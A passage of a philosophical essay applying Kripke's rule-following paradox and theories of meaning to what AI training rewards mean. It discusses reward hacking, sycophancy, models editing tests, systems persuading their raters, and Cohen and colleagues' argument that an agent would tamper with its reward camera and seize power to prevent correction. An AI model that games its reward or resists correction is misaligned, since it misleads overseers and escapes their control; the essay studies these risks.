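Another defence uses Condorcet's jury theorem to show that a group can differ from its members. Suppose that 11 people each judge a case correctly with a probability of 80 per cent, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right 98.8 per cent of the time, so its verdict can serve as a standard for each member. But if each person is right only 40 per cent of the time, as might happen when judging a cow on a dark night, the majority of 11 is right about 25 per cent of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the correct answer is independent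 of the vote, whereas communal agreement was supposed to determine that answer.

### Correction instead of a vote

A better version of the view ties correctness to how people correct their verdicts by looking again and giving reasons, rather than to what they say at any one moment. If everyone calls an animal a horse in the dark, they stop when the sun comes up and somebody walks over to it. Barman and colleagues attribute this version to Kripke, writing that an extension is correct because it survives a community's practice of correction. The whole community can then be wrong, as long as this practice would eventually expose the error.

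But communities also change their minds for bad reasons. If every change counts as a correction, the reward still means whatever the community last agreed it means. To count only good changes, the theory needs a standard for what makes a change good. Some philosophers accept that this standard has no further explanation. Alexander Miller, drawing on John McDowell, holds that people can follow rules because they have been trained in a practice, and that we can't describe this training without already using ideas such as meaning. Robert Brandom describes practice in terms of the commitments and entitlements that speakers attribute to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether this is enough, because a pattern of what people ought to say may fit several interpretations, just as a pattern of what they do say does.

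George Wilson, in his reading of Kripke, thinks that what people mean by an expression "gets settled only over the course of time". This suits the case where nothing yet settles whether an answer with 12 details is worse than one with 10. Raters might argue about such answers for a few years and reach a stable view. Critics have replied that Wilson's account may collapse into subjectivism. Optimisation makes this worry more pressing, because a system that writes millions of answers with 12 details in the meantime will influence the view that people reach.

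### Selecting for shared errors

Requiring agreement changes which errors an optimiser can exploit. Suppose a system writes 1,000 wrong answers, and its reward depends on unanimous approval. Ten answers have a flaw that no rater notices. Each rater has an independent 10 per cent chance of approving each of the other 990.

| Number of raters | Ordinary wrong answers that all approve | Answers with the shared flaw that all approve | Share of approved wrong answers with the shared flaw |
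|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 10 | 99.9% |

Five raters let through about 10 wrong answers, compared with 109 for one rater. But almost all of those 10 have the shared flaw, so training reinforces that flaw in particular, and adding more raters of the same kind doesn't help.

In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues studied panels of reward models, known as ensembles. Combining the scores of several models worked better than using one, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs. It didn't eliminate reward hacking, because every member shared some errors. For example, all the models in an ensemble could overrate answers formatted as lists, and the optimised system then wrote more lists.

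Those were small models, but newer ones also make many of the same mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Liu and colleagues similarly found that the same pattern misled two different judges.

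Human communities can have the same weakness. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Small trials had suggested users liked the new version. Some expert testers had said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

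A theory that equates correctness with the current vote has trouble explaining what went wrong, because the ratings were a vote. A theory based on correction explains it better, because the same public that had rewarded flattery in single answers objected to it once people compared and discussed examples. OpenAI accepted the objection, and the earlier ratings came to look like a mistake.

A developer can also raise its score in a public vote by choosing which system to enter. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, chance in the votes would make the best score about two standard errors too high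 on average. The paper also reported that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent increased its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on a test that resembles the Arena, but did not improve its general knowledge. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis. Voters may really prefer the answers of a model with a higher win rate, so the higher rate isn't a deviant result in itself, but it is poor evidence of qualities they weren't judging.

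### Training on a practice

In 2024, the philosophers José Antonio Pérez-Escobar and Deniz Sarikaya drew strategies for AI alignment from Wittgenstein's later work. They argue that words and formulas never fully determine how they are used, even in mathematics, and that people coordinate because they share psychological traits, social groups and a culture. More precise instructions therefore help but can't be enough. They propose that training should show a system how various people carry out commands in various contexts, and include information about those people. The system could watch people who understand each other, or carry out commands itself while trainers say only whether the result is satisfactory. Developers could also build different systems for different groups.

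Trainers would not give reasons for their verdicts, because the system could misinterpret the reasons too. But if training selects answers by a bare verdict of "satisfactory", an optimiser can learn to flatter the trainers, a problem Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya do not discuss. Using trainers from different cultures would offer some protection, since an answer that charms people in one culture may irritate people in another, but it would not protect against errors that nearly everyone makes.

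A deeper problem with their account of learning by watching is that any finite set of demonstrations fits many rules. A deviant reading could therefore enter when the system translates what it sees into formal rules of its own, the step they say is free from the alignment problem.

They acknowledge that none of their strategies settles what to do in a new context. Their example is a chess tournament where each player has one minute per move, and a player accidentally knocks over some pieces and puts them back. The organisers can make a rule afterwards about whether the time spent replacing the pieces counts, but until they do, there may be no standard by which either answer is wrong. Such cases are rare in chess, but an optimiser can continually produce unfamiliar outputs.

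Barman and colleagues point out that an ongoing practice holds a speaker to a rule, while a model under test faces only a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". Their point is about tests, but it also applies to reward models. During training, a reward model scores new outputs as if it were still a member of the community, although there may no longer be anyone correcting it.

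*Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* shows how easily a method can leave out the community's practice. The paper describes rule-following as a matter of training, correction and shared criteria, and notes that the sequence 2, 4, 8 could continue with 16, with 10 or, under a suitable cubic formula, with 7,004. But its algorithm takes a series of past datasets, extends the trend in their statistics, and balances the result against their average, with no one in a position to correct it if it continues the series wrongly. The chosen statistics and the method of extending them determine what counts as a correct continuation, a role that the paper's philosophical introduction assigns to the community.

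### Can correction keep up with the search?

Developers can bring the practice back by collecting new judgements as training proceeds. People can't review everything, but they may not need to. Suppose a system writes a million answers a day and people review 1,000 at random. If one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward, a day's review has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Once optimisation has made the exploit a hundred times more common, reviewers will see about ten examples a day. An exploit that spreads is therefore easy to find if people can recognise it. Random review offers much less protection against rare but dangerous exploits, and none against those that reviewers mistake for good work.

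Each correction also has to apply beyond the case that prompted it. If a person rejects an answer with 100 details, the system could learn to avoid exactly 100 details, to avoid more than 50, or to avoid padding. People usually interpret a correction in similar ways, and when they don't, somebody corrects them again. A system under optimisation tends to settle on whichever interpretation leaves the most reward available. Correction can still succeed if people's later objections rule out such interpretations faster than the optimiser finds new ones, but no general result guarantees this.

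### When the system changes the practice

Developers can learn a lot from a community's practice because it is public and members can disagree, explain themselves and point out one another's mistakes. Members can condemn extreme outputs, such as an answer with 100 details, but they may have no settled view on an answer with 12. The system they are supposed to correct can also influence them.

Language models can change people's opinions. In another study from 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models in conversations about 707 political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants. Additional training for persuasion increased a model's effect on opinions by as much as 51 per cent. Training and prompting that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The experiments concerned political opinions rather than standards for judging answers, but a system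 rewarded for approval can similarly raise its score by changing people's standards instead of meeting them.

As with individual dispositions, developers could fix the standard at a certain date so that a system can't change it in its own favour. But a record of the community's practice up to that date can't correct deviant readings the optimiser finds later. If the practice can keep changing, the community can respond to those readings, but the optimiser may also be able to influence the changes.

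Communities have rules about how people may influence one another. A court discards a bribed jury's verdict, even if the jurors sincerely came to believe it. People could likewise reject a change in their standards that a system caused by lying. Developers could also keep some reviewers from seeing the system's outputs until their judgements are needed, then compare those judgements with regular users'. These safeguards work best against influence that breaks a recognised rule. They work less well if users gradually come to expect longer and more flattering answers from reading so many of them, because no one has lied and, after a few years, there may be few unexposed reviewers left.

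Some social accounts of meaning do not depend on shared verdicts. Claudine Verheggen, developing an idea of Donald Davidson's, argues that speakers must have used words to communicate with others, but need not mean what the rest of a community means. On her view, error is possible because speakers interact with other people and with a world they share. If a system persuaded a community to trust a useless drug, the community could then still be wrong, and its members could find out by noticing that the patients were not recovering.

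## Can the outside world fix what the reward means?

Externalists about meaning hold that facts outside speakers' heads help to determine what their words refer to. Whether a drug cures people is such a fact, since a useless drug stays useless even if a community comes to trust it. On this view, the designers of a reward can mean a real feature of the world, such as patients recovering, even if neither they nor their raters can always recognise it.

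### Water and its lookalikes

In 1975, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argued that "water" still referred to H2O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because people on each planet used the word for whatever was the same liquid as the samples around them. A traveller from Earth who called the liquid in a Twin Earth river "water" would have been wrong, even though nobody at the time could have detected the mistake.

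Kripke had defended a similar view of natural kinds in lectures in 1970. Gold is the element with atomic number 79, so a yellow metal made of other atoms is not gold, even if it passes every test a jeweller knows. People had words that referred to gold for thousands of years before anyone had heard of atomic numbers.

Externalism allows for errors that everybody shares, which is hard to do with accounts based on individual dispositions or communal agreement. A siren world would still be a mistake even though it looks wonderful however people inspect it. Externalism also covers cases nobody has considered, since the chemistry of an undiscovered liquid already determines whether it is water.

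### Which kind is it a sample of?

A glass of river water is a sample of H2O, but also of liquids, drinks and things that dissolve salt. Pointing at the glass does not settle which of these kinds the speaker means. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny called this the qua problem, because the speaker has to name the sample *qua* (as) a member of one particular kind.

If she says she meant the same liquid as this, Kripke's sceptic can question what she meant by "same liquid". In a passage about "green", Kripke has the sceptic reinterpret "same colour" as "same schmolor", a relation that fits her past use equally well. "Same liquid" could likewise mean "same schliquid", which groups H2O found before today with XYZ found later. Chemists can tell her what is in the glass, but not which relation she meant. Some philosophers give the sceptic a separate answer, that words attach by default to the more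 natural kinds.

Preference data raise the same problem. An answer that a rater preferred is an example of a helpful answer, of an answer that looks well researched, and of an answer that people approve in a hurry. Ordinary outputs that fit one of these descriptions usually fit the others, but an optimiser can find outputs that don't.

### Fodor's causes and Millikan's functions

The philosopher Jerry Fodor tried to explain what a thought means by the pattern of its causes. Horses cause people to think "horse", and so do cows on dark nights. But cows prompt the thought only because horses do, whereas horses would still prompt it if no cow ever fooled anyone. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. On his theory, it is why the thought means horse and why thinking it about a cow is a mistake. He did not need to specify the conditions under which people judge correctly, such as good light or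 a well-rested observer.

Critics ask why the dependence runs in that direction. The obvious answer is that people use "horse" to mean horses, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. It is also unclear how the theory applies to "plus", because numbers don't cause anything.

Millikan's *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990) uses biological functions to reply directly to Kripke. The function of a heart is to pump blood, because pumping blood helped earlier hearts to proliferate. Making a rhythmic sound did not help, so it isn't a function even though every heart does it. Unlike dispositions, functions therefore set a standard that behaviour can fail to meet.

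Her main example is the male hoverfly, which darts off to intercept passing females. It takes the angle of a moving spot on its retina, subtracts a tenth of the spot's angular speed, and turns by the result plus or minus 180 degrees. For a spot at 60 degrees moving at 100 degrees per second, this gives a turn of 130 degrees. Suppose no female had ever produced a spot moving at 500 to 510 degrees per second. All past successes would then also fit a "quoverfly" rule, which is the same except that the fly stays put at those speeds.

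Millikan answers that no ancestor caught a female *because* it followed the quoverfly rule. Dropping the exception makes the explanation no worse, just as a coat keeps its owner warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red. She admits that this assumes an objective difference between natural properties and grue-like ones. Without that difference, the sceptic could describe the ordinary rule as the one with the exception.

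People are not born with a rule for "plus", so Millikan also needs functions that individuals acquire. A rat that falls ill after eating soap will avoid the taste of soap from then on, and avoiding it becomes one of the rat's biological purposes even if no rat has ever eaten soap before. In the same way, general human learning mechanisms and lessons in arithmetic could together give someone the purpose of adding. Millikan leaves it to psychologists to identify those mechanisms, so she describes what sort of fact could favour plus without identifying the fact itself. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare say that she and Kripke agree that people mean plus and not quus for "external" reasons.

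### Near causes and far causes

Every theory that explains meaning by causes has to choose which cause in a chain is the meaning. A male hoverfly reacts to a spot on its retina, which usually comes from a female. Its near rule is to turn by the right angle when the spot moves, and its far rule is to catch females. Millikan counts both as purposes, with the near rule as a means to the far one. A fly that chases a pebble follows the near rule but fails at the far one, and catching pebbles never helped flies reproduce.

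Millikan did not discuss trained networks, and reinforcement learning differs from her example because training strengthens whatever led to a high score, including an answer that only looks good. If, throughout training, the score was high only when the world was good, then the good outcomes help explain why the behaviour persists. The first time the system gets a high score by tampering, Millikan could call it an accident, because the system has succeeded in an abnormal way. But once training has reinforced the tampering a thousand times, it is part of the history that sets the function.

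Fodor's theory also has trouble with near causes. His response was that a horse can affect someone through sight, sound or smell in endlessly many patterns, none of them essential to the thought, so the horse is the only common factor. A reward that arrives through a single channel lacks this variety. If a camera reports the state of the world, cutting the camera's link to the reward cuts the world's link too. But a camera that is no longer pointed at the relevant part of the world can still affect the reward. The world's link therefore depends on the camera's, and not the reverse, which on Fodor's theory suggests that the reward means the camera's reading. More sensors would help, although something has to combine their readings into one number, and that number is another near cause.

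### An agent that tests its own reward

In their 2022 paper "Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward", Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne based an argument about advanced AI on the ambiguity between near and far causes. Cohen explains the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and connects it to what philosophers call the problem of distal content.

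Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the digits, and an agent receives the result as its reward. This assumes away the usual difficulty of measuring the right thing, but two hypotheses still fit all the agent's past rewards. The far hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the near hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. The agent could test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.

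The argument relies on six assumptions:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes account of the value of information.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the far hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap.
5. Some available course of action would give the agent enough power to secure its reward against interference.
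6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker ones, including people, in a contest it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to the test, which refutes the far hypothesis. The last two lead from the test to disaster, because an agent that maximises the camera's reading over a long future has a reason to stop people from ever correcting it. In an article on The Decoder, an AI news site, Cohen and Hutter concluded that humanity would probably not survive if such an agent were deployed.

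A bias that makes an agent safe over a short period may be too weak over a long one. Suppose that the agent receives 0.6 at each step, that a test means giving up one step's reward, and that forging the number would give it 1 at every later step. If the near hypothesis has a probability of 1 per cent, testing has an expected gain of 0.004 for each future step, so it is worthwhile if the agent cares about more than 150 steps. At a probability of one in a billion, the agent would have to care about more than 1.5 billion steps. This calculation ignores the risk that people notice and switch the agent off.

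The test shows what determines the number the agent receives, but it does not show what the designers meant, which was the state of the world. An agent could know this and still maximise the camera's reading, if its program selects actions to do that. The argument does not refute externalism about the designers' words, but externalism does not give the agent a reason to care what those words refer to.

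### How secure are the assumptions?

Cohen himself gives a case where the third assumption fails. For a program that only plays chess, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler explanation than "reward comes from a computer on planet Earth that records a win", and the program has hardly any way to test which is right. He expects this gap in simplicity to shrink for agents that need a detailed model of computers and cameras anyway.

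One of his interviewers suggested teaching the agent the difference by sometimes putting paper in front of the camera during training and marking those rewards as false. Cohen answered that the marking would need its own signal, such as a button. The training data would then fit a new near hypothesis, that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. The sceptic argues in the same way, treating each correction as one more case that a deviant reading can fit. Each correction also makes the near hypothesis a little more complicated, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether enough corrections could rule it out in practice. Replacing the reward with observations of human behaviour doesn't remove the ambiguity either, because people may have acted to do good or to get human-like actions recorded on the machine.

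Turner's objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*, that networks need not come to want reward, also applies here. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. The agent must find out what counts as success in each game, so it has to treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it can interfere with that observation. This reply works for agents that keep learning their goals as they act. A language model usually receives no reward after training, so it could not run Cohen's test in the same form, though it may still see test results and users' praise.

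Later writing suggests that the near hypothesis is one candidate among several. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a system that pursues reward, one with a mixture of trained habits and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that reward is a plausible aim because it is simple and needs no roundabout reasoning, and that the same is true of several other aims along the causal chain. A comment on *Physics of RL* gives a reason to expect reward-seeking in particular. Training on many tasks may favour a habit that earns reward in all of them, provided that what the system learns on one task carries over to the rest.

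People are a partial counterexample to the whole argument. Natural selection favoured whoever left the most descendants, but few people aim for that, and many use contraception. Cohen thinks evolution was too slow to adapt people to such inventions, whereas a learning algorithm can train a system on imagined situations before they arise.

Designers can build agents for which the other assumptions are false. An agent that cares only about the next hour has little use for experiments, and one that can only send text to a person in a sealed room may have no way to gain power. Cohen has also designed an agent that plans for the worst plausible outcome and defers to a human mentor when every option looks bad. The argument is therefore a good reason to avoid one kind of agent, but not a forecast of how all agents will behave. Its premise about the data is much harder to avoid, because near and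 far causes fit the same rewards whatever the agent does later.

### Do tests and proofs anchor a reward?

Developers often reward a system for results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests. No rater is involved, so the system can't earn reward through flattery. When Wang trained a small model to solve mathematics problems, its accuracy collapsed when weak judges scored its answers but held steady when the answers were checked against the answer key.

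A passed test is still a near cause of the reward. Programmers want software that works for every user, but a test checks only a few inputs. Models trained on test results can write code that special-cases those inputs, or they can edit the tests, as some models did in ImpossibleBench.

Formal proofs cover infinitely many cases at once. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Suppose a programmer wants a function that sorts lists, and rewards a system for producing any function with a verified proof that its output is always in ascending order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is correct. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. The checker establishes that the function meets the formal statement, but somebody still has to judge whether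 the statement expresses what the programmer wants.

How well an outside check fixes the reward's meaning depends on the goal. If a mathematician wants to know whether a particular formal statement is a theorem, a verified proof is almost exactly what she wants. For software, the same kind of proof is a proxy for user satisfaction, though a much better one than a handful of tests. In both cases the reward is a signal sent by a machine, so a system that could forge the signal could get the reward without a proof.

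### Is there a kind behind "helpful" or "fair"?

Water turned out to have one underlying nature, but people gave the name "jade" to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike. "Helpful" may be more like "jade". Instructions for mending a tap are helpful if the tap stops dripping, and whether it stops is as much a fact about the world as what water is made of. Condolences are helpful in some other way, and the two seem to share no hidden structure.

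The word "fair" is difficult because it could refer to any of several precise properties. Suppose a lender's model approves 80 per cent of the people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not, in each of two groups. If half of the first group would repay but only a fifth of the second, then 80 per cent of approved borrowers in the first group repay and 50 per cent in the second. The error rates are equal, yet approval is much better evidence of repayment in the first group. As long as the model approves some people who won't repay, no adjustment can make both measures equal across the groups. The lender could not learn which property "fair" refers to by collecting more data about borrowers.

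In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued that moral words don't work like "water". They imagined a Moral Twin Earth where people use "right" much as we do, to guide and criticise conduct, but where their use tracks a different property. If "right" worked like "water", the two communities would be talking about different things, but most people feel that they would be disagreeing about what is right. "Fair" seems to behave in the same way, which is a reason to doubt that samples of fair decisions could fix its reference. Some moral realists reject the intuition, and developers who rely on externalism to fix the meaning of a reward for fairness would have to agree with them.

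### A standard that nobody may be able to apply

Externalism settles how to judge the cases an optimiser selects when the goal refers to a real kind in the world. For example, if "helpful" means that the tap stops dripping, an answer with 12 details is worse than one with 10 only if it fixes fewer taps. If no such kind exists, or if the designers' samples belong to several kinds, externalism doesn't settle which of the remaining readings is correct.

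Even when the facts settle whether a score is right, developers may be unable to use them. Suppose a system rewarded for curing a disease finds a drug that removes every sign doctors can measure but leaves the disease in place. The score is wrong from the first patient, but nobody can tell until someone invents a better test. Such imitations may be rare in nature, but an optimiser will tend to find them whenever they are easier to produce than the real thing, because both earn the same reward.

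Like Cohen's agent, developers can change a near cause while leaving the far one alone. If they break the tests for a correct program and the system abandons the program to satisfy the broken tests, they learn something about what it pursues. According to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, this matters because systems that behave identically in training may act in radically different ways afterwards, depending on their motives. But the method separates only the causes that developers think of, and a system that recognises the experiment may behave differently.

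Persuasion can't turn XYZ into water, so an external standard is harder for a system to change than people's approval. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) formalises this advantage. It calls a learning process uninfluenceable if, roughly, the reward depends on facts about the environment that the agent cannot affect, so its actions can only reveal the reward. The paper contrasts this with an algorithm that is supposed to ask a user for a password but instead tells the user the password, because it is rewarded for correct entries. To get this advantage, developers would have to tie the learning process to the facts themselves, but in practice they have only reports of those facts.

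What a word refers to can also change without anyone being persuaded of anything. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding that later speakers inherited. If a system filled the world with imitations of something, and people learned the word for that thing from the imitations, their grandchildren might use the word correctly for the imitations.

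## Can the naturalness of some properties fix what the reward means?

The externalist account of "water" and Millikan's account of the hoverfly both assume that some properties are more natural than others. The philosopher David Lewis based a separate reply on this assumption.

### Lewis's proposal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* explains naturalness through comparisons. Being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish. Green is more natural than grue, and addition is more natural than quaddition. People who use "natural" this way usually think these differences would exist even if intelligent life had never evolved. Lewis held that some properties are perfectly natural and that finding them is mainly a task for physics. In his view, other properties are less natural the longer and more complex their definitions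 in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) and a paper the following year, Lewis used naturalness to answer Hilary Putnam, who had argued that a consistent theory can be interpreted in many ways that all make it true. Lewis replied that a correct interpretation best balances making true the sentences people are disposed to assert with assigning natural properties to their words. If several interpretations tie, the words are indeterminate between them. Plus and quus fit the woman's past sums equally well, but plus is more natural, so she meant plus.

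Kripke had already rejected a similar suggestion, that addition is the simpler hypothesis. He argued that simplicity can help people choose between hypotheses about some fact, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact for the hypotheses to be about. Lewis's version escapes this objection because he takes naturalness to be part of what makes it true that the woman meant plus, rather than evidence of a further fact about what she meant.

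### Simple in which language?

If naturalness helps to make a meaning correct, it can't depend on how somebody writes the candidate meanings down. Ordinary simplicity does depend on this, because any theory, however contrived, can be written as one short law. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, points out that anyone can invent a symbol Ξ that stands for all the laws of a theory together and then write the theory as Ξ = 0.

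Readings A and B show the same thing. They agree on answers with up to ten details, and A looks simpler because B needs a separate clause for answers with more. But suppose people describe an answer by d, the number of details it has above or below ten.

| Vocabulary | Reading A | Reading B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of details, x | x | x up to ten details, 20 − x above |
| Distance from ten details, d | 10 − d up to ten details, 10 + d above | 10 − d |

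Now A needs the extra clause. The second vocabulary isn't perverse, since someone who thinks of ten details as ideal might well use it.

Lewis would answer that the only vocabulary that counts is the one whose basic terms stand for perfectly natural properties. Nobody has a complete list of these properties. Sider objected in 1995 that greenness and grueness may both have only infinitely long definitions in such terms, which would make them equally natural. "Helpful" is even further from physics than "green", so its definition would be at least as hard to measure.

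Scorzato suggests using measurement instead. A single direct measurement gives a value with one connected range of error, such as 20 degrees give or take one. If someone examines an emerald close to the critical date and is slightly unsure of the time, her result is one connected region when described by colour and time, but it splits in two when she translates it into "grue" and "bleen". She therefore can't have measured grue directly with that precision. This test would count against a reading that jumps, as quus does when it drops to 5. It doesn't separate A from B, because a count of ten details, give or take one, gives scores from 9 to 11 on A and from 9 to 10 on B, and both are single ranges.

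Scholz (2024), in *Conceptual Spaces*, raises a problem for any test based on how minds represent things. Such tests identify concepts that are natural for us, and we may have those concepts because they have worked so far. Scholz thinks we also need natural divisions in the world itself to explain why they work.

### Did Lewis hold this view, and does it work?

Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, argues that Lewis put forward the balance of use and naturalness to answer Putnam on Putnam's own terms, and never believed it. On Lewis's own theory, sentences get their meaning from conventions. For example, people try to say "it's raining" only when it is raining, and they expect the same of others. These conventions don't extend to sentences too long for anyone to use, and for those Lewis did appeal to naturalness. He held that the most natural extension of the rules for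 ordinary sentences also covers the very long ones. Schwarz thinks Lewis could do without even this appeal, because if two grammars differ only over sentences that nobody can understand, it hardly matters whether either is correct.

It does matter with an optimised reward. An answer with 100 details is like one of those unused sentences, except that the optimiser produces it and somebody has to decide whether it is any good. Schwarz doesn't discuss rewards, but on his modest interpretation of Lewis, naturalness is needed for the kind of case that optimisation makes common.

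Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, takes a position between Schwarz and the usual interpretation. He thinks naturalness affects meaning only through rationality. We interpret people charitably, as having beliefs and desires that are reasonable given the lives they have led. Someone who has seen many green emeralds has enough evidence to believe that all emeralds are green but not that they are all grue, so we credit her with the first belief. The relevant naturalness is therefore whatever makes a belief reasonable on little evidence. Weatherson argues that this differs from the naturalness of physics, since colours are easy to generalise about but play no central part in the laws of nature.

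This version could favour B, because it is hard to see why a reasonable person who wanted helpful answers would want endless details. But that judgement depends on knowledge of what people reasonably want, which isn't in the formulas for A and B. Lewis's principles of charity included such knowledge. One of his examples was that people don't have a basic desire for a saucer of mud, although mud is no less natural than soup.

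Robert Williams raised another problem in 2007. As Drobňák (2022) explains it in *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge*, naturalness may rule out deviant interpretations that rearrange the intended one, but not candidates of an entirely different kind. Grue has a longer definition than green because it adds an exception to it. Williams's rival interpretation needs no such exception, because it takes all our words to be about numbers. Schwarz agrees that naturalness might not exclude this interpretation, but thinks that linguistic conventions do so first. Weatherson holds that Lewis's theory, correctly understood, is immune to the challenge. A deviant reading of a reward may likewise be a simple function rather than a complicated variant of what the designers meant.

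### What natural properties do for prediction

A more practical argument for naturalness is that it makes predictions more reliable. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, find only limited support for this. They simulated drawing 100 objects at random from a population of 10,000 and using the share of the sample with some property to estimate the share of the population with it. The average error was below 4 percentage points, even when the property was just membership of a randomly chosen set. A gerrymandered property can therefore support good predictions, provided that whether an object has it doesn't depend on whether the object is sampled. Grue-like properties violate that condition by definition, and in the worst cases the estimates for them were wrong by 99 points.

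Thorn and Schurz generated populations of a million objects clustered around eight prototypes, then compared natural categories, which followed the clusters, with categories that cut the space into eight equal slices. The natural categories gave slightly more accurate estimates from small samples, and the advantage faded as the samples grew.

These results assume random sampling, but an optimiser doesn't choose outputs at random, so they offer no assurance about the highest-scoring answers, however natural a property goodness is. Thorn and Schurz also accept that sampling alone gives no reason to prefer a function to the kind of twin Lauc describes, which matches it on every sampled input and differs on all the others.

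### Do different learners find the same concepts?

If properties differ in naturalness, different minds should tend to arrive at the same ones. The philosophers Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne suggest that any intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe are far more likely to have a word for triangles than for figures with three to five sides, none more than one and a half times as long as another. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has made a similar conjecture about machines. His natural abstraction hypothesis, set out in 2021, is that the information about a physical system that matters far away from it fits into a short summary, that people's everyday concepts are such summaries, and that a wide variety of learners will discover the same ones.

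In 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell published a formal version. Suppose that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once the variable is known, X₁ carries no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to work out the variable.

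The bias of a bent coin roughly meets both conditions if X₁ and X₂ are two long series of tosses. Either series reveals the bias, and someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one series from the other.

If Alice's variable satisfies redundancy and Bob's satisfies mediation, Alice's variable must be a function of Bob's. Given the value of Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Alice can calculate her variable from either of them and must get the same result. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so the value of Bob's variable determines the value of Alice's. If both variables are natural, each person can translate the other's concept into their own.

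The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately, which makes it usable for real concepts but also leaves room for deviant ones. The errors are averaged over the situations Alice and Bob expect. A concept that matches Alice's except in one situation in a trillion meets the conditions almost as well as hers, and an optimiser may search for that situation. The theorem also assumes that the learners already agree in all their predictions. It is still a conjecture that people and trained networks share natural concepts in this sense. A 2023 review by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner found little experimental evidence and a large gap between the theorems available then and the claims about AI they were supposed to support. The 2025 theorem narrows the mathematical part of that gap.

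In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared trained networks directly and proposed that networks are converging on a shared model of reality, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They took pictures with captions, found each item's nearest neighbours in a vision model and in a language model, and measured the overlap. Better language models overlapped more with vision models. The highest score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance for ten neighbours among 1,000 items, but Huh and colleagues asked whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

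Stronger evidence came in 2025, when Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's numerical representations into another's without training on any matched examples. The translations were often very close to the second model's own representations. But these models had all learned from human writing, so they may share our concepts for that reason and not because the concepts are natural.

Critics have since weakened the general claim. Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even when the networks share nothing meaningful. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, although networks still tended to agree on which items are close neighbours. Akarsh Kumar and colleagues showed in 2025 that two networks can produce the same picture with very different internals.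 One network, which people had evolved by repeatedly choosing images they liked, drew a skull, and changing a single weight could alter a meaningful feature such as the mouth. The same kind of change produced distortions with no clear meaning in a network trained by the standard method to draw the same skull.

Agreement about neighbours is useful for ordinary cases, but it gives little guidance on outputs far from anything in the comparison. Networks can also agree on the wrong thing, since different designs learn many of the same non-robust features. A and B both depend on the same concept, the number of details, so two learners could share that concept perfectly and still disagree about whether the eleventh detail is an improvement.

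### When the simpler function is the wrong one

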